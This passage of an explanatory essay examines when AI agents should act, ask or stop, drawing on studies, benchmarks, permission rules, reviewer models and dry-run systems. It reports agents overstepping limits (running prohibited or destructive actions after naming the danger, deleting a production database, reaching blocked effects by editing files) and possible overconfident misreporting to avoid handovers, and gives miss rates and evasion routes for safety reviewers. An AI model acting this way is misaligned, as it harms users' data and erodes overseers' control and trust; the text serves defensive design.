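DelegationBench mostly concerns permission for harmless actions, but other experiments have looked for the same gap with dangerous ones. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. Models first judged a short description of each case, then judged the full record of the run, and finally took over the run just before the risky step.

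The models recognised over 98% of the risks in the descriptions and 60–88% in the full records, but when they had to act, only 5–26% of their continuations were completely safe. The tests included no safe cases, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on both recognition tests. The researchers also selected cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the 5–26% figure does not measure how often current agents act safely in ordinary work.

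The same models were much safer when a separate call to the model reviewed each proposed action. Tang and colleagues had the model restate the situation in general terms, criticise the action, and send it back if it was risky. The share of safe continuations rose from 18% to 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9% to 72% for GPT-4o. A prompt that only emphasised safety raised the shares to 55% and 54%, respectively. So the models had useful knowledge that they did not apply while working on the task.

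*SEAM* (2026) paired harmful computer tasks with harmless versions. Without a reasoning step, models answered "stop" in 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also in 38–44% of the harmless ones, an error that a test with only dangerous cases would miss. With reasoning, several models often wrote down the danger and went ahead anyway. One did so after noting that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker. DeepSeek-1017, at its default effort, had written down the conflict in 81–87% of the runs in which it did harm. Two specialised computer-use agents almost never wrote it down, and they may never have connected the facts.

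*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of three open models to find out whether the safety information disappears before the model acts. It used 60 test cases in which an action was possible but a stated policy prohibited it. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "block" but still preferred the prohibited action in 16 cases, Mistral Small did so in 35, and Gemma 3 did so in all 60.

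A probe trained on the models' internal states while they judged an action could still distinguish permitted from prohibited actions when the models were choosing one, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. Chen and colleagues then altered the internal states in a direction that made "block" a more likely judgement. This shifted the choice of action only 1–4% as much as an equally strong change in a direction fitted to that choice. Putting the word "block" in the prompt shifted the choice strongly. A written verdict therefore seems to influence these models more than the internal state that produces it. The study measured choice by the relative probability of candidate tool calls in a simulated workspace, and its models are much smaller than the leading ones.

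Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, turned the mismatch into a quantity that fits the classical framework. They decoded a model's apparent belief about its situation from its internal states and estimated how much it valued each outcome from its past choices. The gap is

R = (expected value of the best action under that belief) − (expected value of the action taken)

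A program that looks up its action in an optimal policy has an R of zero. When GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small grid to collect a key and open a door, its R averaged 0.47 when it had to act at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Part of the remaining 0.27 may be measurement error, since the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before it. Guessing among the four moves would predict 25%.

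How much better judgement can help depends on how reliably the agent follows it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) separates two routes to a harmful action: the model can choose it, or it can choose to refuse and then do it anyway. Suppose the folder agent decides to ask in 90% of cases but deletes the files regardless in a fifth of those, and always deletes them when it decides to act. It then deletes them without permission in

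0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 28% of cases

Perfect judgement would lower this only to 20%. If the agent always followed its existing judgement, the figure would be 10%.

### When an uncertain agent gains from deferring

Even an agent that always followed its own judgement would hand over control at the right times only if it were pursuing the person's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent pursuing that goal has a reason to accept human control as long as it is unsure what the person wants.

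In their game, a robot considers an action whose value to a person, U, is known to the person but not to the robot. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

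where E is the expected value. For the folder, U is 10 with a probability of 0.8 and −10 with a probability of 0.2. Acting is worth 6 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the gain is 2. (In the earlier examples the person could supply the right decision, which was worth 10, whereas here they can only veto a wrong one.) Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. If it is certain, waiting gains nothing.

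The agent is uncertain about what the person wants, which the usual confidence estimates do not cover. For example, an agent can be 99% sure that its command will delete the exports without knowing whether anyone wants them deleted.

People also make mistakes. If that is the only drawback to asking, the corrected threshold rule reduces to a comparison of error rates, and the agent expects to gain from deferring only if the person's error rate is lower than its estimate of its own. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time should defer to someone who is wrong 10% of the time, but it won't if it thinks it is wrong only 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. If the overconfidence measured in coding tasks extends to agents' judgements of what people want, it would weaken their reason to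 accept correction.

The loss from waiting can cancel the gain from deferring. With the earlier average loss of 2.5, the value of waiting falls from 8 to 5.5, so the agent should act without deferring. The off-switch game is therefore close to the classical calculation with the loss from waiting left out.

Deferring isn't always the agent's best choice when it shares the person's goal, even if the person is rational and asking takes no time or effort. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also involves deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its script is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

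| | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the person approves only on version 2.0, because they don't know which script the agent has, and the average value is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the old script without asking and asks only about the new one. If the agent could tell the person which script it had, the person could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2. Acting alone has an advantage because the person lacks this information, so a permission prompt that describes the action properly can remove that advantage.

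In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two more objections: an agent might not value learning what people want, and it might not be certain that deferring will reveal it.

For language-model agents, the premises of the off-switch argument are a larger problem than its mathematics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists these premises: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could write the first premise into their robot, but a language model has no such line of code, and its tendency to ask is learned. The models that You and colleagues tested often asked for help even when asking guaranteed a loss, which an agent maximising its score would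 not do. This deference is not evidence that the models defer for the reasons the off-switch argument gives, and it may not survive a change in training.

### What training rewards

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and subtracts k for each question. Let g be the chance that a guess passes. If someone answers the question and the answer guarantees success, asking earns 1 − k, so the model learns to ask when

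g < 1 − k

This resembles the threshold rule, but it uses the trainer's losses instead of the user's. Deleting the only copy of a file earns 0, the same as leaving the task unfinished. If nobody answers questions during training and the task stays unfinished, asking earns −k, which is less than the 0 earned by a guess that is certain to fail. A model trained this way could put finishing the task ahead of the care its user wants.

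A popular test of tool use scores models in a similar way. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, studied the multi-turn part of the BFCL leaderboard, where two of the four categories withhold something the model needs. For example, a user asks the model to buy shares but doesn't name the company. Under the benchmark's own definition of the task, the model should ask a question, but the scoring program skips that turn. The scripted user never answers, and a model that asks a second time when the script expects an action fails the whole item.

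Liu and Han compared each incomplete request with a complete version of it. They counted a decision as correct if the model attempted the action when it had everything it needed and held back when it didn't. A model that always acts, or always asks, would score 50%. On 223 pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%, the best of seven models, but it ranked sixth on the official score.

They then added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask. In the category with missing details, it attempted the action on 22.8% of the incomplete turns, up from 11.4%, and its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Its decisions over the matched pairs did not measurably improve. The opposite instruction improved Gemma 4 31B's decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

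This is good evidence that a respected benchmark can reward guessing, but it is not evidence that any company has trained a model on such a score, or that doing so caused the gap in DelegationBench. Training that treated all failures alike could explain the indifference to stakes that Ji and colleagues observed, but their agents may instead have failed to recognise the danger.

Rewarding a model for correct results doesn't have to discourage it from asking questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards the model for its final answer and for how it interacts with the user, but gives neither reward unless the answer is correct. When information is missing, a direct answer fails, so the model learns to ask. This works because guesses fail and someone answers the model's questions, whereas a coding agent's guess may pass the tests and still not be what the user wanted.

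Others reward the question itself. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the reply increases the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the right answer. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) targets "early suspicion, late action", in which a model seems to detect that something is missing but keeps working. Its reward for stopping to ask shrinks by a constant factor with each earlier turn. With a factor of 0.8, a question after three turns receives about half the reward of an immediate one. OpenAI's training on when to seek confirmation also shows that developers do not reward only finished tasks.

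### Honest error and misreporting

An agent that wrongly reports a 95% chance of success may have misjudged its chances, or its training may have taught it to report more confidence than its other signals support, because low reports lead to interruptions. Recalibration can correct a misjudgement if the error is stable. But if the agent has learned to avoid interruptions, its reports may change again when the designer moves the threshold for interrupting it.

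Even a small incentive to avoid handovers could lead an agent to overstate its confidence. Under Hathidara's reward for accurate confidence, an agent that states confidence c when the true probability is p loses (c − p)² on average. Suppose a harness hands over whenever c is below 75%. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 75% loses only 0.05² = 0.0025, so the agent gains by exaggerating if a handover would lower its training reward by more than that. If the true probability is 50%, reporting 75% loses 0.0625. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest in the borderline cases where the threshold is supposed to help.

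This kind of misreporting would not require any intention to deceive. Reports would cluster just above 75%, and they would fall when the prompt made clear that a low number would not stop the run. Honest overconfidence should be about the same whether or not a low number would stop the run.

There is little evidence that models misreport what they rely on. The forecasting model's internal states held a better-calibrated signal than its stated probabilities, which shows that a report can leave out available information. Chen and colleagues' results show that an action can do so too. But a probe can extract information that the model never uses, so neither finding establishes that a model reported something other than what it was relying on. When Chen and colleagues' models preferred the prohibited action, they still gave the right verdict, "block", so they failed to act on an accurate report.

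## Which classical designs still work, and in what form

If a model can correctly judge that an action is prohibited and still request it, it needs limits that don't depend on its compliance. The office assistant had limits of this kind, which its users set.

### Constraints that users set

Scerri and colleagues let users forbid or require particular states and actions. The chance of ever reaching a state had to be zero if the user forbade it and one if the user required it. Some users forbade meetings at noon, which ruled out postponing a meeting into lunchtime. A user who always answered when in the office could forbid every action except asking while they were there.

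The planner worked backwards from each prohibition. It ruled out any action that could lead to a forbidden state. If this left another state with no permitted action, the planner forbade that state too, along with any action that could lead to it.

Suppose a user forbids leaving a database without a backup, and a script that the agent can't control deletes each backup after a week. If new backups stop, the database will eventually have none. If the agent has no way to restart them, the planner rules out stopping them, even though nothing disappears that day.

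When the planner compared actions, it put avoiding forbidden states and actions first, meeting requirements second and expected value last, so no expected benefit could justify a forbidden action. The design therefore still works for an agent that misjudges its own decision quality.

To test it, Scerri and colleagues merged the constraints of all their users into a set of ten. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the meeting planner and reduced the average number of available actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. Computing a policy took 28% less time, and 53% less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states. But no single user was able or willing to write ten constraints, and even with all ten, the assistant still needed the planner to choose among the many strategies that remained.

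Today's equivalents are permission rules, which allow, forbid or require approval for named actions, and sandboxes, which limit what any command can reach. *PegasusAI Studio* describes rules that let an agent running scientific workflows edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but require it to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. This is partly because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. The classical planner automatically blocked steps that might lead to a state in which the rules no longer held. Here the designers had to identify that risk themselves, because a harness has no table showing where each command leads.

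Permission rules also depend on recognising an action in all its forms, and people tend to write them too broadly. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow, for example, any command beginning with "python" at another 43%. The second kind is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python script can delete files, change permissions or send data.

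A sandbox largely avoids this problem, because it blocks writes to protected locations whatever command is used. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, and users can switch on a sandbox that also isolates its shell commands from the network. A sandbox works when harmful actions affect different places from useful ones, so neither limit would protect the old exports, which are inside the folder that the agent has to tidy.

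Rules can instead refer to consequences. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach other people or systems. If no rule applies or the label is uncertain, the program asks the user. This default is safe but takes up the user's attention. The program also labels whole tools instead of individual calls, so a shell gets the same label whether the agent is listing a folder or erasing it.

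### A reviewer outside the acting model

Some decisions depend on context that a fixed rule can't capture. The office assistant handled these with a policy table that specified when to ask and that no later reasoning could override. A harness can recover some of that independence from the agent's reasoning by having a second model review each tool call before it runs.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, now has a second model review agents' actions by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the reviewer as a small model that is lenient when little is at stake and becomes stricter as the stakes rise. It can open files before deciding, since a command such as "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does. If it blocks an action, it sends its reason to the acting agent, which can often find a safer way to continue without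 interrupting the user.

Allowlists and sandboxing already cover many commands, so the reviewer handles only a small share of them. Cursor reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The system therefore rarely interrupts users, but these figures don't measure how well it protects them. If 1% of reviewed actions were dangerous, a 4% block rate could mean that the reviewer caught all of them and stopped three harmless actions for each one, or that it caught none.

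Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of Cursor's own development sessions, plus invented dangerous cases, but they do not report a miss rate. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear.

Anthropic does report error rates for auto mode, the corresponding system in Claude Code. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Because the reviewer doesn't see the explanations, the agent can't use them to talk it into approving something. Anthropic found that including both the explanations and the tool output made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without them, the reviewer sometimes lacks a relevant fact.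 For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

The review starts with a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The two stages together missed 17% of dangerous actions but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary ones.

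Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If 80 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the filter alone misses about 5 of them and wrongly stops about 843 harmless actions, while the full system misses about 14 and wrongly stops about 40. The second stage prevents roughly 800 unnecessary blocks but lets through about 8 more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 97 times as bad as an unnecessary block. That condition seems to hold for ordinary coding, where an unnecessary block usually means one retry. The second stage is not worthwhile for commands that could erase a production database, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

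The 17% also comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Other tests of auto mode have produced very different results:

| Test | Who ran it | Result for dangerous cases | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic's own sessions | Anthropic | 17% missed | 0.4% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% missed | Not reported |
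| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 7% missed | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests in software operations | Ji and colleagues | 81% missed | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| Harm hidden inside tools | Wu and colleagues | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% |

The second row uses the same dangerous commands that human testers saw. The testers rejected only 13.6% of them, while auto mode blocked 89%. This is good evidence that auto mode is better than an inattentive person at noticing obviously dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about subtle ones. For the third row, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the system, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo attacked it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks that Apollo had shared and those it had withheld.

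The independent results are much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. More than a third of the resulting changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing such files. Even among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

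The 81% that Ji and colleagues reported is not an everyday miss rate, because they chose difficult requests and published in April, before Anthropic made several improvements. But the result fits Anthropic's own account of its errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Models seldom err when a written rule settles the case and the prompt supplies every fact, but a reviewer often has to infer what the user agreed to.

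Auto mode and Auto-review also make a narrower judgment than the classical transfer rule did. They judge whether an action is acceptable, but don't estimate how soon a person would reply or how much that person would add. After repeated blocks, auto mode asks a person because the agent is stuck, even though the person may not be able to help. A controller trained on intervention outcomes could decide whether asking is likely to help.

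### Delay actions that keep a decision open

A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell what an unfamiliar script will do. Running the script somewhere harmless first would show what it does, and this is one modern form of the delay action. The office assistant gained time by postponing meetings, and a software agent can often do so by writing a draft, working on a separate branch of the code, or staging changes that take effect only when someone commits them. Scerri and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested, as future work, that an agent could make a reversible decision and let the user undo it.

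An incident in April 2026 shows why such a delay matters. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, though the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying that a deletion made through its website could be undone for 48 hours, but one made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both.

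Assuming the constant reply rate used earlier, a person who takes five minutes to respond on average has a 3% chance of responding within nine seconds. Someone who takes ten hours on average has a 99% chance of responding within 48 hours. But in both cases, someone first has to notice that a response is needed. The recovery period protects only the data, and the customers' software still stops working as soon as the database disappears.

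*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that stages every change an agent makes. The agent runs commands without a permission prompt for each one, and YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command. The agent can inspect what changed and return to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes before committing them.

This moves the person's work to the end of the job, when there may be a lot to read. In the folder example, a delay was worth up to 4 with a perfect reviewer but is worth only about 0.5 with a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the agent's mistakes.

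Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, checks each change before it takes effect. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command there with the network disabled, and records which files changed, what the command printed and which connections it attempted. A separate model compares a summary of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

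The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task was paired with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
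| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious reviewer that guesses at an action's effects can prevent most of the harm, but only if it also blocks most of the matching harmless actions. Letting the reviewer observe the effects removes nearly all of those unnecessary blocks. In one task, the user asked the agent to migrate a database. Auto mode allowed a command that also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the change because it lost data without a backup. The agent then made a backup, ran only the migration script and completed the task with the tables intact.

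Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for the agent and the reviewer, so their comparison with auto mode doesn't test the product as sold. With those models held constant, replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. The improvement must come from the different review procedure. A dry run still needs a capable reviewer. When a weaker model reviewed the observed effects, unnecessary blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

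Caper is also fast and cheap. Its reviewer typically took 3.2 seconds, and the average task cost $0.019, compared with $0.017 when the same reviewer worked without a dry run. In the classical models, the penalty for such a short delay is close to zero.

The same tests show that it helps to keep the judgement outside the acting agent. With YoloFS, the agent saw its own changes after each command and had to decide whether to undo them. It undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of the 102 tasks ended in harm. Harm occurred in 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing.

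Delay actions fail once an effect spreads beyond what the harness can restore. On a second benchmark, which includes tasks that leak passwords and other credentials, harm was slightly higher with YoloFS than with no protection (21.2% against 19.7%). Restoring a file does not recall a password that the agent has already sent. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network during the dry run, but it then can't fully rehearse a task that depends on a live outside service. An email or a payment has to be delayed before it is sent, by holding it as a draft.

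### Sequences that end by stopping

When a delay runs out, the agent needs a fallback. The office assistant's strategies usually ended with the agent making the decision, because the harm from waiting grew so quickly. Scerri and colleagues counted choosing not to act as a decision by the agent, so the A in their strategies can mean either acting or doing nothing. It helps to separate the two for a language-model agent, because much of its work can be left undone without serious harm.

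Suppose a successful action is worth 10 and a failed one −10, as before, and leaving the task undone is worth 3. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 20p − 10. This exceeds 3 only if p is above 65%.

An agent that is right 80% of the time should therefore still act when nobody answers, but only if 80% is its actual success rate. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, the agent running GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of its tasks but predicted 73% when it reviewed the finished work. Based on that prediction, acting would appear to be worth 4.6, when it would actually be worth −3. Ending with the agent in control would be worth 6 less than stopping. A failed patch on a benchmark is less serious than a wrong deletion, and the model is now old, but the example shows why the harness should use the recorded success rate in this calculation instead of the agent's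 own estimate.

Stopping also changes how long the agent should wait. In the earlier case with a 90% chance that the person is at their desk, the right limit was 8.4 minutes because an answer was worth 4 more than acting. An answer is worth 7 more than stopping, so with the same reply rate and wait cost, waiting is worthwhile as long as

0.2 × b × 7 > 0.5

where b is the current probability that the person is there. This holds until b falls to 36%, after about 13.9 minutes of silence. An agent with a poor fallback should wait longer.

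If the agent is actually right only 35% of the time, asking and waiting up to 13.9 minutes for an answer before stopping is worth 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the earlier strategy of waiting up to 8.4 minutes and then acting. The two strategies differ only when nobody has answered within 8.4 minutes.

Auto mode already ends this way when a script starts Claude Code with no person present and the reviewer keeps blocking its actions. The harness then terminates the run. The harness has to enforce the stop because a model that has learned to finish tasks may keep looking for another route.

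Stopping is a poor fallback when the unfinished state is harmful, as with the half-finished migration, so the agent should get any approval it needs before it starts such work. Stopping also loses value when the agent is better than its record suggests. If the agent is right 95% of the time, acting is worth 9, and each unnecessary stop loses 6.

### A complete strategy for a database clean-up

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete obsolete customer accounts from a live database. The request doesn't define "obsolete", and some accounts that look unused may belong to seasonal customers. A strategy that combines all four designs could work as follows:

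1. The harness gives the agent read-only access to the live database and a disposable copy to work on. Fixed rules keep it away from the backups, their settings and its own permissions.
2. The agent writes a deletion script and runs it on the copy. A separate reviewer compares the affected records with the request and returns any script that goes too far.
3. The harness shows a person how many accounts the script would remove, with examples and any linked orders, and waits for an answer.
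4. If the person approves, the harness runs that exact script on the live database. It hides the accounts for seven days before erasing them, so that someone can still restore them.
5. If the person refuses or the time limit passes, the harness ends the run. The accounts stay as they are, and the script and the question remain available for later.

The time limit depends on these invented figures:

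| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a script is right after passing the dry run | 50% | Logs of 40 earlier clean-ups |
| Average reply time when the person is available | 60 minutes | Logs, including time spent on unanswered questions |
| Share of wrong scripts that the person refuses | 60% | Logs of planted test requests |
| Value of a right deletion, a wrong one and no deletion | 10, −10 and 3 | The user |
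| Loss from each minute of waiting | 0.01 | The user |
| Chance that the person is available today | 90% | A guess |
| Share of wrong deletions that someone reverses within seven days | 50% | A guess |
| Value of a wrong deletion that someone reverses | 0 | A guess |
| Share of right scripts that the person approves | 100% | A guess |

With the recovery period, a wrong deletion is worth −5 on average instead of −10. Acting without an answer is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from stopping. If the person answers, half of the scripts are right and earn 10. Of the wrong ones, the person refuses 60%, which leaves the accounts alone, and approves the rest. Before any loss from waiting, an answer is therefore worth

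0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5) = 4.9

This is 1.9 more than stopping. The harness should keep waiting while b × 1.9 ÷ 60 exceeds 0.01, which gives a time limit of about three hours. The whole strategy is worth 3.9.

The team can't be sure that stopping is the better fallback. The logs record 20 successes in 40 clean-ups, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 65%. The recovery period lowers the rate above which acting beats stopping from 65% to 53%, which is well within that range. The team can be more confident that a mistake would be small, because the two options differ by only 0.5 at the recorded rate.

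The guess about recovery has a larger effect. If nobody notices a wrong deletion within seven days, an answer is worth only 3.9 and the time limit falls to 90 minutes. The strategy is then worth 3.1, barely more than leaving the accounts alone. The team could improve this guess by hiding a few test accounts and recording how long people take to notice.

The result depends most on how carefully the person checks the script. If they refuse only 13.6% of wrong scripts, as in Anthropic's test of human reviewers, an answer is worth about 3.04. The gain over stopping is too small to justify even a short wait, so the agent should leave the accounts alone without asking.
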